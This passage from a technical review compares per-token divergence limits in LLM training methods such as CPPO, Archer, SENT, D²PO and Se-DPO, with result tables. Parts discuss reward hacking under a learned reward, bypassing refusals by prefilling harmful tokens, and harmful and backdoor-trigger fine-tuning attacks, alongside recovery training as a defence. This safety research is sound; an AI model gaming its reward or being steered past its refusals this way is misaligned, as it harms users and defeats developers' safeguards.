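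Qi, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound with this cap, equal to 4ξ times the total divergence along the response. If the average divergence is 0.015 at each of 8,000 tokens, the bound is 480, which is far below 360,000 but still useless as a guarantee. This bound gives every position's divergence the same weight. Mao and colleagues derive a similar bound in an appendix and note that the coefficient levels off for early tokens, but they base their method on the linear version.

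All these bounds also assume that the limits hold, which a mask can't ensure. The mask removes a token's own contribution to the gradient, but updates from other tokens change the same parameters and can still move its probability further from the rollout policy. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that DPPO's mask also does nothing to bring a token back once it has crossed the limit. They replace the mask with a smooth penalty that applies when an update pushes a token away from the rollout policy. It multiplies the token's gradient by 1 − D_t/δ, where D_t is the change in the sampled token's probability and δ is the limit. This factor falls to zero at the limit and becomes negative beyond it, which pulls the token back. Mao and colleagues tried a softer version of CPPO that shrinks gradients near the limit without reversing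 them, and it performed about as well as the mask.

### The anchor is the rollout policy

The rollout policy is the model as the text-generating program ran it. Large training systems use one program to write responses and another to compute gradients, and the two can give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. In models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, a rounding error can send a token to a different subnetwork. Li, Liu and colleagues describe cases in which a token's probability is 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other.

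Many training systems measure divergence from probabilities that the gradient program recomputes with the old parameters. When Qi, Zhou and colleagues switched a stable version of DPPO to these recomputed probabilities, with no other change, the gap between the generation and gradient programs' probabilities grew and training collapsed. Measuring divergence from the probabilities computed during generation also avoids the recomputation, which they say takes about a quarter of the training compute.

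This anchor still moves after every round, and CPPO's experiments had no penalty for diverging from the starting model, so the total change had no explicit limit.

In the earlier example, a model complies with a harmful request 1.5% of the time, and the first token decides whether it complies. A total variation limit of 0.15 lets the probability of a compliant opening rise by up to 15 percentage points per round, so it could reach 100% in seven rounds. With PPO's clipping at 20%, the same change would take about 23 rounds, because a ratio limit is far stricter for rare tokens. Replacing the ratio with total variation therefore removes some incidental protection against unlikely but harmful openings, and CPPO's position weights do not restore it.

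A model can over-optimise a learned reward even with a stable trust region. Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with DPPO against a reward model, and the reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450. The later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a separate judge compares responses. The researchers attributed the decline to reward hacking and reported results from the step 150 checkpoint.

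## Looser limits at uncertain tokens in reasoning training

Constrained SFT restricts the tokens that decide whether a model refuses, and CPPO sets its strictest limits on early tokens. Several researchers who train reasoning models instead propose loosening the constraint at the few tokens that decide the outcome, because a model can't improve without changing its decisions there. In Brown and colleagues' per-token solution, the best policy departs from the reference only where the choice of token affects the result, so a strict penalty at those tokens reduces reward the most.

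To find such tokens, these researchers use entropy, which measures how uncertain a next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ P(v) · ln P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. In the earlier three-word example, the reference model's probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.54 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10.

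### A KL penalty weighted by certainty

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, multiply each token's KL term by a power of the reference model's certainty:

weight at position t = ( (H_max − H_t) / H_max )^k

H_t is the reference model's entropy after the prefix, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. The exponent k has to be large because a trained model usually puts nearly all its probability on one token. The table gives the weights for a vocabulary of 20 characters when the reference model divides its probability between two of them.

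| Probability of the likelier character | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At k = 150, the value used in the main experiment, the penalty is almost all-or-nothing. The right exponent k also depends on vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about four times as high, so k would have to be about four times as large to give the same weights.

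Vassoyan and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct result. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 49% of sums of two eight-digit numbers right. Its failures usually began at a few "critical tokens", where it had to copy a number longer than any in its training data and dropped a digit. It never recovered from such an error. It was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

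With the weighted penalty, the model learned faster, and its probability of choosing correctly at two critical tokens rose and stayed high. With the uniform penalty, that probability kept falling back toward its starting value.

This test is very narrow, with one small network, one rigidly formatted task and a shift of a single digit. In a separate comparison over nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 did only slightly better than the uniform penalty, with wide error margins. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and dropped sharply at 10,000. Because the weight cannot exceed one, the weighted penalty is weaker overall than the uniform one. Vassoyan and colleagues did not compare it with a smaller uniform coefficient.

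The method also depends on the model being uncertain where it errs. Models pretrained on longer numbers started out more accurate but tended to plateau, because their remaining errors were mostly miscopied or repeated characters that were less related to the critical tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting does not address overconfidence.

### Different limits for certain and uncertain tokens

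Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, apply the idea to larger models with a method called Archer. They treat the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each response as reasoning tokens and the rest as knowledge tokens. Archer then sets two limits for each group:

| | Low-entropy tokens | High-entropy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient toward the starting model | 0.001 | 0 |
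| Clipping margin around the rollout policy | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The researchers reason that reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model combines what it already knows, so its factual predictions should stay the same while its logical transitions change. They trained four models and tested all of them on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tested two of them on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

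| Model and subject | Before training | GRPO | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 48.3 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 49.7 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 53.3 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code | 17.0 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 23.9 | 38.7 | 39.8 |

The gains are consistent, but they don't isolate the KL weighting. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty at all, and their clipping margins were 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The ablations vary one setting at a time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored on one version of LiveCodeBench:

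| Setting | Values tried | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient, low-entropy tokens | 0, 0.001, 0.005 | 26.6, 29.4, 26.2 |
| Clipping margin, low-entropy tokens | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 24.6, 28.7, 26.0 |
| Clipping margin, high-entropy tokens | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 27.7, 28.7, 29.4, 26.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the model's entropy fell quickly and its answers became repetitive, so a small penalty on low-entropy tokens seems useful. It is less clear whether exempting high-entropy tokens helps. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that a uniform penalty slows learning and lowers final performance, but none of their reported ablations applies a penalty of 0.001 to every token.

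The evidence for looser clipping is more direct. Accuracy rises from 27.7% to 29.4% as the clipping margin for high-entropy tokens grows from 0.2 to 0.5, but it drops to 26.0% at 0.6, below the result with no loosening. Because the drop is so abrupt and the scores have no error bars, the gain may be partly noise.

### Penalising only the tokens that reduce exploration

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also penalise only low-entropy tokens, but their aim is to prevent entropy collapse, which often occurs during reinforcement learning when a model becomes certain too early and stops trying alternatives. Their method, SENT, applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 to the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and no KL penalty to the rest.

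Within the low-entropy group, SENT gives a very small set of tokens a coefficient of 2. It chooses them by subtracting the batch average from each token's log-probability and from its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. The product is large when, for example, the model already favoured a token and the response did well. Rewarding that token again makes the model even more certain. SENT also orders the training questions, starting with those on which the model's sampled answers mostly agree.

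On the same six mathematics benchmarks, SENT raised average accuracy over GRPO from 38.7% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 61.5% to 66.5% for Qwen3-14B. An ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separates the KL penalty from the ordering of questions. These are the averages of its six scores:

| Version | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 35.4 |
| GRPO with ordered questions | 42.1 |
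| GRPO with KL on low-entropy tokens | 42.3 |
| The same, with the stronger coefficient on selected tokens | 43.3 |
| Full SENT | 43.8 |

GRPO left this model worse than it was before training, so much of the improvement comes from avoiding that damage. Ordering the questions helps almost as much as the basic KL penalty. Cao and colleagues vary how many tokens they select but do not report varying the two coefficients or applying 0.5 to every token.

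SENT's coefficients are 500 and 2,000 times as large as Archer's, although both papers trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and Archer's results already got worse when its coefficient was raised to 0.005. The papers used different data and response limits (2,048 tokens for SENT and 32,768 for Archer), which may explain part of the discrepancy. Neither paper's coefficients can serve as a general recommendation.

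Archer and SENT also measure entropy in the model being trained, whereas Vassoyan and colleagues measure it in the fixed reference. The difference matters once training has changed the model's predictions. Suppose the reference makes the wrong choice 90% of the time at some token, and training raises the probability of the right choice to 99%. The token now has low entropy, so the penalty begins to pull the model back toward the reference's error. The KL at that token is 2.2 nats. Archer's coefficient makes the pull negligible, but SENT's could make it comparable to the learning signal.

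### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The best-known evidence that uncertain tokens matter concerns the learning signal and involves no KL penalty. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on AIME problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.67. Words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, and word endings and fragments of code and formulas had the lowest.

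The researchers then trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. In one version, they kept the learning signal only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was at least as high as with all tokens:

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
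| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training Qwen3-8B on only the other 80% gave much worse results.

Masking a token removes the reward's direct effect on the model's prediction at that position, whereas a KL weight sets how strongly the prediction is kept close to the reference model's. A masked token receives neither the reward signal nor a KL penalty, but its prediction can still change through shared parameters. The results of Wang and colleagues therefore show where the reward signal is useful, but not where a KL penalty should be weaker.

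Concentrating the learning signal can even increase divergence. In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) scale each token's reward signal by its entropy rank within the response. They continued training for five steps from each of three checkpoints of one run, using either these weights or equal ones. The entropy-based weights moved the policy 1.4 to 2.3 times as far in KL as equal weights did, although the parameters moved no further. At a checkpoint from an ordinary DAPO run, however, the entropy-based weights moved the policy only 0.86 times as far.

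Liu, Wang and colleagues compared masking low-entropy tokens with constraining them. On Qwen3-4B, Archer averaged 67.1% on mathematics with the constraint and 66.0% with masking. Keeping those tokens in training seems better, though the gap is small.

### Where the 80/20 result breaks down

Masking helps less on smaller models and can make them worse. In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the 80/20 rule to GRPO on three Qwen2.5 models and tested them on two American math competitions, the AIME and the AMC.

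| Base model | GRPO | 80/20 rule | Relative surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15% | 11.64% | 14.25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53% | 17.86% | 21.83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05% | 29.88% | 31.24% |

The last column is their own method. Entropy describes a position but ignores which token the model actually sampled there, so they combine the two in a relative surprisal index:

RSI_t = 1 + ln π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / H_t

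The index is near 1 for a predictable token and strongly negative for a token much less likely than the entropy suggests. Its probability-weighted average over the possible next tokens is zero. If there are only two possible tokens and they are equally likely, both score zero. If one has a probability of 99%, it scores 0.82 and the other scores about −81. Lv and colleagues drop tokens that score below −6 as too erratic and tokens that score above an upper limit as too predictable.

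That upper limit was 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three models in order of size. Each was the value that performed best on the test problems out of three. With a limit of 0.9 for all three models, the gains over GRPO are 0.5, 3.3 and 0.1 points. The method also masks the learning signal, and its formula removes a token's KL term along with the reward term, so no penalty keeps the model close to the reference at dropped tokens.

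How one picks the top fifth of tokens matters too. When tokens are ranked across a whole batch, long, uncertain responses keep most of their tokens, while short, confident ones can lose nearly all of theirs. Zhao, Xie and colleagues tested both ways of ranking on Qwen3-8B-Base. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 24.4%, while the rule scored 19.3% when ranking across the batch and 32.2% when ranking within each response. These are single runs, and DAPO's score had a standard deviation of five points across three seeds. The batch version reached 30.2% with the training script that Wang and colleagues released, so other settings clearly matter as well.

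### When to protect a decision and when to free it

The two approaches rest on opposite assumptions about the reference model. In constrained SFT, the assumption is that the chat model refuses correctly and that the new data may teach it otherwise. In the addition task, the pretrained model often drops a digit, and the reward identifies the mistake. The constraint should therefore protect the reference model's decisions only where they are right.

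In the earlier examples, a coefficient of 1 preserved refusal under a flawed reward, holding harmful compliance to 4.0%. The same coefficient also prevented most of the learning in a model that answered correctly 10% of the time, keeping it from improving beyond 23%.

A developer cannot tell from entropy whether a model's consistent behavior is desirable or mistaken. With two options, the entropy is 0.078 nats whether the model refuses a harmful request 98.5% of the time or makes a particular mistake 98.5% of the time.

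| | Reference is right | Reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Firmly refuses a harmful request | Firmly refuses to explain how to "kill" a Linux process |
| High entropy | Refuses a disguised harmful request 60% of the time | Drops a digit in half of its long sums |

A penalty that grows with certainty is appropriate in the top left and bottom right cells. Like constrained SFT, it protects firm refusals, so the two methods conflict much less than they appear to. But it also preserves confident errors, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident hallucinations. It also gives the least protection to refusals the model is already unsure about.

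Entropy is also an imperfect guide to whether a token matters. Zhao, Xie and colleagues express a token's influence on success as the product of two factors. The first is the probability that two independent draws of the token differ, which can be computed from the model's probabilities. The second is half the average squared difference in the chance of success when the draws differ, and estimating it requires sampling continuations. The product is Young's harm information with success in place of harm.

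On mathematics, the second factor was roughly constant across most entropy ranks and about six times as large in the top 0.25%, so entropy was a reasonable guide there. It could mislead badly about refusals:

| Choice | Entropy, nats | Chance that two draws differ | Second factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thus" or "So", equally likely and interchangeable | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse (98.5%) or comply (1.5%) | 0.078 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

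Archer might also exempt tokens that affect whether a model refuses from the KL penalty. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened nearly all its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If these were equally likely after "I", the second token would have an entropy of about 0.69 nats, even though both options refuse. That might be high enough for Archer to exempt the token, although "I can" in the same place could begin a harmful answer. Archer's tests covered mathematics and code, so they do not show whether this happens.

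Some methods use more than entropy to choose where the penalty applies. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) reports its best results when the KL penalty applies only to tokens with a positive advantage and falling entropy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the ordinary penalty on tokens it classifies as essential to the reasoning, and drops it on redundant tokens when a response runs too long. Huang and colleagues also constrain important tokens more tightly, because a model can gain the most there by exploiting a flawed reward.

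This concern is weaker when a program can check the answer, because the reward then usually identifies the reference model's mistakes. That is a good reason to loosen the limits at uncertain tokens on mathematics problems. But a program that checks mathematics answers provides no evidence about whether a refusal was correct, so a developer needs to test the reference model's refusals separately before deciding which to protect.

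## Token weights in preference optimisation

When a program checks the answers, a developer can loosen the divergence limit on a token without changing the reward. This is harder in DPO, which infers a response's reward from how far the policy's probability for it has moved from the reference model's. A weight on a token therefore changes both the inferred reward and the limit on divergence.

Let ρ_t⁺ and ρ_t⁻ be the log-ratios ln(π/π_ref) of the tokens at position t in the preferred and the rejected response. For one pair, DPO minimises

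−ln σ(m), where m = β · Σ_t ρ_t⁺ − β · Σ_t ρ_t⁻

Every token's contribution to the margin m has the same coefficient β.

### What a weight on a log-ratio means

Token-weighted versions of DPO multiply each ρ_t by a weight w_t. This could mean that the token counts more toward the reward, or that its divergence has a different penalty. To tell these apart, suppose the total reward is a sum of per-token rewards r_t with weights a_t, and the KL coefficient at position t is βw_t. If the developer fixes all the weights in advance, the backward recursion for position-dependent penalties gives, at the best policy,

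β · Σ_t w_t ρ_t = Σ_t a_t r_t − V₁(x)

V₁ cancels between the two responses, as before, and only the penalty weights w_t multiply the log-ratios. The reward weights a_t change the assumption about what the preference labels measure, but they don't appear in the loss.

Formally, then, a larger weight on a log-ratio is a stricter limit. At the best policy, a token with twice the weight needs only half the log-ratio to account for the same difference in reward. Early in training the effect is the opposite, because the gradient of the loss is

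−σ(−m) · β · ( Σ_t w_t g_t⁺ − Σ_t w_t g_t⁻ )

and doubling a token's weight doubles the first push on it. Constrained SFT avoids this conflict by dividing each token's loss by its coefficient. DPO adds up all the tokens before applying the sigmoid, so it can't do the same. Since DPO often runs for a single pass over the data, a heavily weighted token may well end up further from the reference than it would under uniform weights.

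### Separate terms for reward and divergence

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds an explicit divergence term to DPO. The method, TDPO, starts from a separate problem at each prefix s, in which the policy chooses the next token to maximise expected reward minus β times the per-token KL. The expected reward is calculated as if the reference model generates the rest of the response. The solution contains a normalising term Z(s). These terms do not cancel as they do in DPO, because the two responses have different prefixes after the first token where they differ.

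Zeng and colleagues remove them by comparing each token's value with the average value of the reference model's tokens after the same prefix. Both values contain β · ln Z(s), so the difference is

β · ρ_t + β · KL( π_ref(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) )

The margin therefore adds the forward KL along the preferred response and subtracts the forward KL along the rejected one. Taken literally, this encourages divergence on preferred responses. A second version treats the preferred-response KL as a constant when computing gradients and halves the whole term, so the term mainly restrains divergence along rejected responses. All positions still have equal weight.

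On a dialogue dataset with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the second version of TDPO reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and its responses were more varied. Later comparisons are less favourable. *TGDPO* (2025) reports TDPO scores very close to DPO's. Huang and colleagues tested TDPO on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo's responses as the baseline. After adjustment for response length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 33.6% of comparisons before training, 37.7% after TDPO and 49.0% after DPO.

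*SparsePO* (2024) learns token weights, called masks, for the reward and for the divergence. The two masks can be the same or independent. If they are independent, a token can count heavily toward the reward whether its divergence from the reference model is limited strictly or loosely. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) derives TDPO and SparsePO from a common framework.

### Discounting later tokens

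D²PO, the method of Shao and colleagues, multiplies each token's log-ratio by a power of a discount factor γ. In this example, two responses have three tokens each, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, so the token weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The last four columns give the factor that multiplies each token's gradient, first when all log-ratios are zero and then when they have the values shown.

| Token | Preferred, ρ_t⁺ | Rejected, ρ_t⁻ | DPO, start | γ = 0.9, start | DPO, later | γ = 0.9, later |
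|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

At the start, the loss is 0.693 with or without the discount, which only weakens the gradients of the second and third tokens. Later, DPO's margin is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 and its loss is 0.105, while with the discount the margin is 1.39 + 0.515 = 1.905 and the loss is 0.139. The smaller margin makes σ(−m) larger, so even the third token has a slightly larger gradient than under DPO.

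When the discount applies to both the reward and the penalty, as in Shao and colleagues' derivation, the trade-off between immediate reward and divergence is the same at every prefix, and the policy gives less weight to later rewards and penalties. If the labels instead measure the undiscounted quality of the whole response, the same loss corresponds to a penalty that weakens toward the end of the response.

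The experiments used the UltraFeedback prompts. In the main setting, each model generated five responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests.

| Model | Before training | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D²PO, β = 0.1, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
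| Llama3-8B | 40.1 / 27.6 | 47.6 / 42.4 | 49.9 / 45.2 | 53.5 / 47.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.2 / 44.1 | 53.4 / 56.7 | 57.1 / 65.2 | 59.7 / 66.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 47.7 / 46.5 | 53.3 / 59.0 | 57.3 / 63.6 | 62.1 / 62.3 |
| Gemma2-27B | 48.1 / 60.7 | 53.7 / 71.2 | 59.1 / 78.6 | 60.5 / 79.8 |

D²PO scores an average of 7.0 points higher than DPO with the same β on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.6 points higher on Arena-Hard. These gains shrink to 3.1 and 0.8 points when DPO uses β = 0.01. A smaller uniform β can therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of discounting.

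This is less surprising given that D²PO, by default, starts the discount at the first token of the prompt. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.98 and a 114-token prompt, the first response token already has an effective β of 0.01. Starting the discount at the response also beat DPO, but by much less. Testing D²PO with a smaller β would be useful, since Shao and colleagues kept it at 0.1.

Shao and colleagues recommend γ = 0.98, which gave the best scores on both benchmarks for the three smaller models in this setting. When other models had written the training responses, γ = 0.95 did better on Arena-Hard for all three. Values above 1 did worse than DPO in the main setting, which they take as evidence that early tokens matter more. But γ = 1.01 multiplies the coefficient by about 20 at the 300th token, so the test changes the overall strength of the penalty as well as its distribution. A schedule with increasing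 weights and the same average would separate the two effects better.

Their theory doesn't determine γ either. It bounds how much total reward a policy can lose relative to the best one. For 500 tokens and γ = 0.98, the bound is at least 900 times the largest per-token reward, while the loss can never exceed 1,000 times that reward.

D²PO preserved some older abilities better than DPO. Llama3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 56.7% with DPO but only to 61.4% with D²PO.

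### Training on the beginning of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of both responses in every pair, which amounts to giving the later tokens a weight of zero. They trained reward models on three datasets and measured how often each model scored the better of two responses higher. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the first dataset.

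| Share of each response kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | DPO, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

The first half of a response seems to contain most of what these methods can learn from the labels, but some large changes don't show up in the overall scores. With 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%.

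The DPO model's win rate was 21.5% before training, so training on the first quarter of each response did not improve it. "Early" means something different here than in work on refusals. The first quarter of a 300-token response is 75 tokens, far more than the first five, which constrained SFT restricts most.

In another experiment, Qi, Qiu and colleagues let a DPO-trained model generate the first tokens of a response and its reference model generate the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than mixing the two models' predictions at every token. The later text can therefore stay close to the reference with little loss of reward. But truncated training doesn't keep it close, because it removes the penalty on later tokens along with the preference signal.

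### Looser limits on informative tokens

In Se-DPO, Zhao, Wang and Wu give each position its own coefficient β_t. They argue that tokens with a strong preference signal should have more freedom to diverge, while the rest should stay close to the reference. They define a token's credit as c_t = β/β_t, so high credit is meant to indicate a loose limit on divergence.

Zhao, Wang and Wu's solution for a single position gives the token's reward as β_t · ρ_t + β_t · ln Z_t. As in TDPO, the normalising terms don't cancel after the responses first differ, even if β_t is the same at every position. Zhao, Wang and Wu drop these terms and call the resulting loss an approximation. Adding the value of later tokens, which their solution omits, would not make it exact, because the credits depend on the tokens that the model has to choose.

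Se-DPO sets every token's credit to 1 for roughly the first 4% of training steps. After that, a small neural network computes each credit from the size of the token's implicit reward, βρ_t, and the reference model's entropy. Se-DPO then rescales the credits to average 1 within each response.

The choice of inputs comes from a theorem about noisy rewards. For a fixed amount of signal, the variance of the margin is lowest when each token's credit is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Entropy serves as a proxy for the noise variance, with a measured rank correlation of 0.86. This is meant to set a tighter limit at uncertain tokens, the opposite of what certainty-weighted KL penalties do in reasoning training. But the network learns by reducing the preference loss, which does not directly penalise variance.

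On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model choosing the training pairs, the results were mixed:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed credits | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's responses to AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but Se-DPO also led after adjustment for length, by 47.4% to 38.2%. On MT-Bench, an 80-question test, it scored below the original model. When a different reward model chose the pairs, Se-DPO averaged above 9 on writing and role-play but below 5 on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

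Zhao, Wang and Wu conclude from the fixed-credit result that credits need to change during training. But the fixed-credit version froze them after the first 4% of training, when the policy had barely changed and its log-ratios contained little information. Credits taken from a completed run and held fixed would be a stronger baseline.

A more basic problem is that the loss multiplies the implicit reward βρ_t by c_t, whereas the derivation gives β_tρ_t, which is βρ_t divided by c_t. If β is 0.1 and β_t is 0.05, the derivation gives 0.05ρ_t, but the loss uses 0.2ρ_t. A high credit therefore tightens a token's limit under the weighted-KL formula instead of loosening it. The method may still work well, but its results are not evidence for looser limits on important tokens.

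### Tighter limits on important tokens

Huang and colleagues limit divergence from the reference model more tightly on important tokens to guard against reward exploitation, because these tokens contribute most of the reward implied by the model's log-ratios. Strengthening the KL penalty in proportion to a token's importance should allow a large change at an important token only when the expected reward justifies it.

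AttentionPO prompts the starting model to judge which of two responses is better. Each response token's weight is the attention from the one-token verdict to that token, averaged over both orders of presentation and rescaled so that the weights average 1 within each response. The heaviest weights often fall on tokens such as "True", "No" and "doesn".

The first token also receives a lot of attention, but Huang and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency of language models and reset its weight to the average. In their data, opening phrases were usually unimportant, which fits poorly with D²PO's emphasis on early tokens. Their baselines didn't include D²PO.

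| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, AttentionPO | 21.6% | 20.2% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |

The choice of tokens seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues trained the Instruct model with attention weights from the weaker SFT model, its length-controlled win rate was only 48.5%, about the same as DPO's.

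### What would separate the two arguments

No reported experiment shows whether limits on important tokens should be loosened or tightened. Se-DPO and AttentionPO both give these tokens larger weights in the loss and differ mainly in how they identify the tokens. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger weights also mean larger gradients, so the gains could come from faster learning at those tokens rather than from the stricter limit. Neither paper tests whether the weights reduce exploitation of a flawed reward.

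SparsePO's independent masks come closest to separating reward from divergence. The paper reports higher rewards and lower KL values at tokens that matter for the preference. But a low KL value could reflect a light penalty or a small divergence, so this result fits either argument.

A direct test would keep DPO's margin unweighted and add a separate KL penalty, stronger on important tokens in one run and weaker on them in another, with the same average strength in both. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a flawed reward model could select the training pairs and a more reliable one score the results. A simpler test for Se-DPO would divide by the credits, as its derivation requires, and compare the result with multiplying by them.

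## What a limit on the opening tokens leaves unprotected

Constrained SFT keeps a chat model's refusals roughly as they were before fine-tuning, but those refusals were already weak, and supplying a few tokens of a harmful answer was often enough to bypass them. Even a perfect constraint would leave this weakness in place, because it can only preserve the reference model's behavior. *No, of Course I Can!* (ICLR 2026) showed on open and commercial models that harmful fine-tuning can also take effect after the constrained tokens.

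The alternative is to deepen the behaviour itself, so that a model which has started badly can still stop.

### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues built examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. Each combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The loss covers only the refusal:

−ln π( r | x, h₁ … h_k )

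Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions that the original model had answered. The ordinary examples were meant to preserve the model's other behaviour and had four times the weight in the loss.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
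|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model also gave fewer harmful responses to automatically optimised prompts (18.4%, down from 36.5%), and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. All the supplied openings were shorter than the longest ones in training, so the results don't show whether the model could recover after several hundred harmful tokens.

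Recovery training is much less effective against later fine-tuning on harmful data. The next table shows attack success rates after further training. Only the constrained runs used warmup.

| Training data | Original model, standard SFT | Recovery-trained model, standard SFT | Original model, constrained SFT | Recovery-trained model, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
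| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Recovery training alone prevents most of the damage on harmless data, but on the harmful examples, more than half of the responses are still harmful. Combining recovery training with constrained SFT gave no consistent gain. The combination did better against identity shifting but slightly worse against the other two attacks.

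One likely reason is that the schedule sets β to 0.1 after the fifth token, where the model had learned to recover from harmful openings, so the model is almost free to unlearn this. The test also supplies no harmful openings, so it does not measure whether the model can still recover from them.

### A penalty for failing to recover

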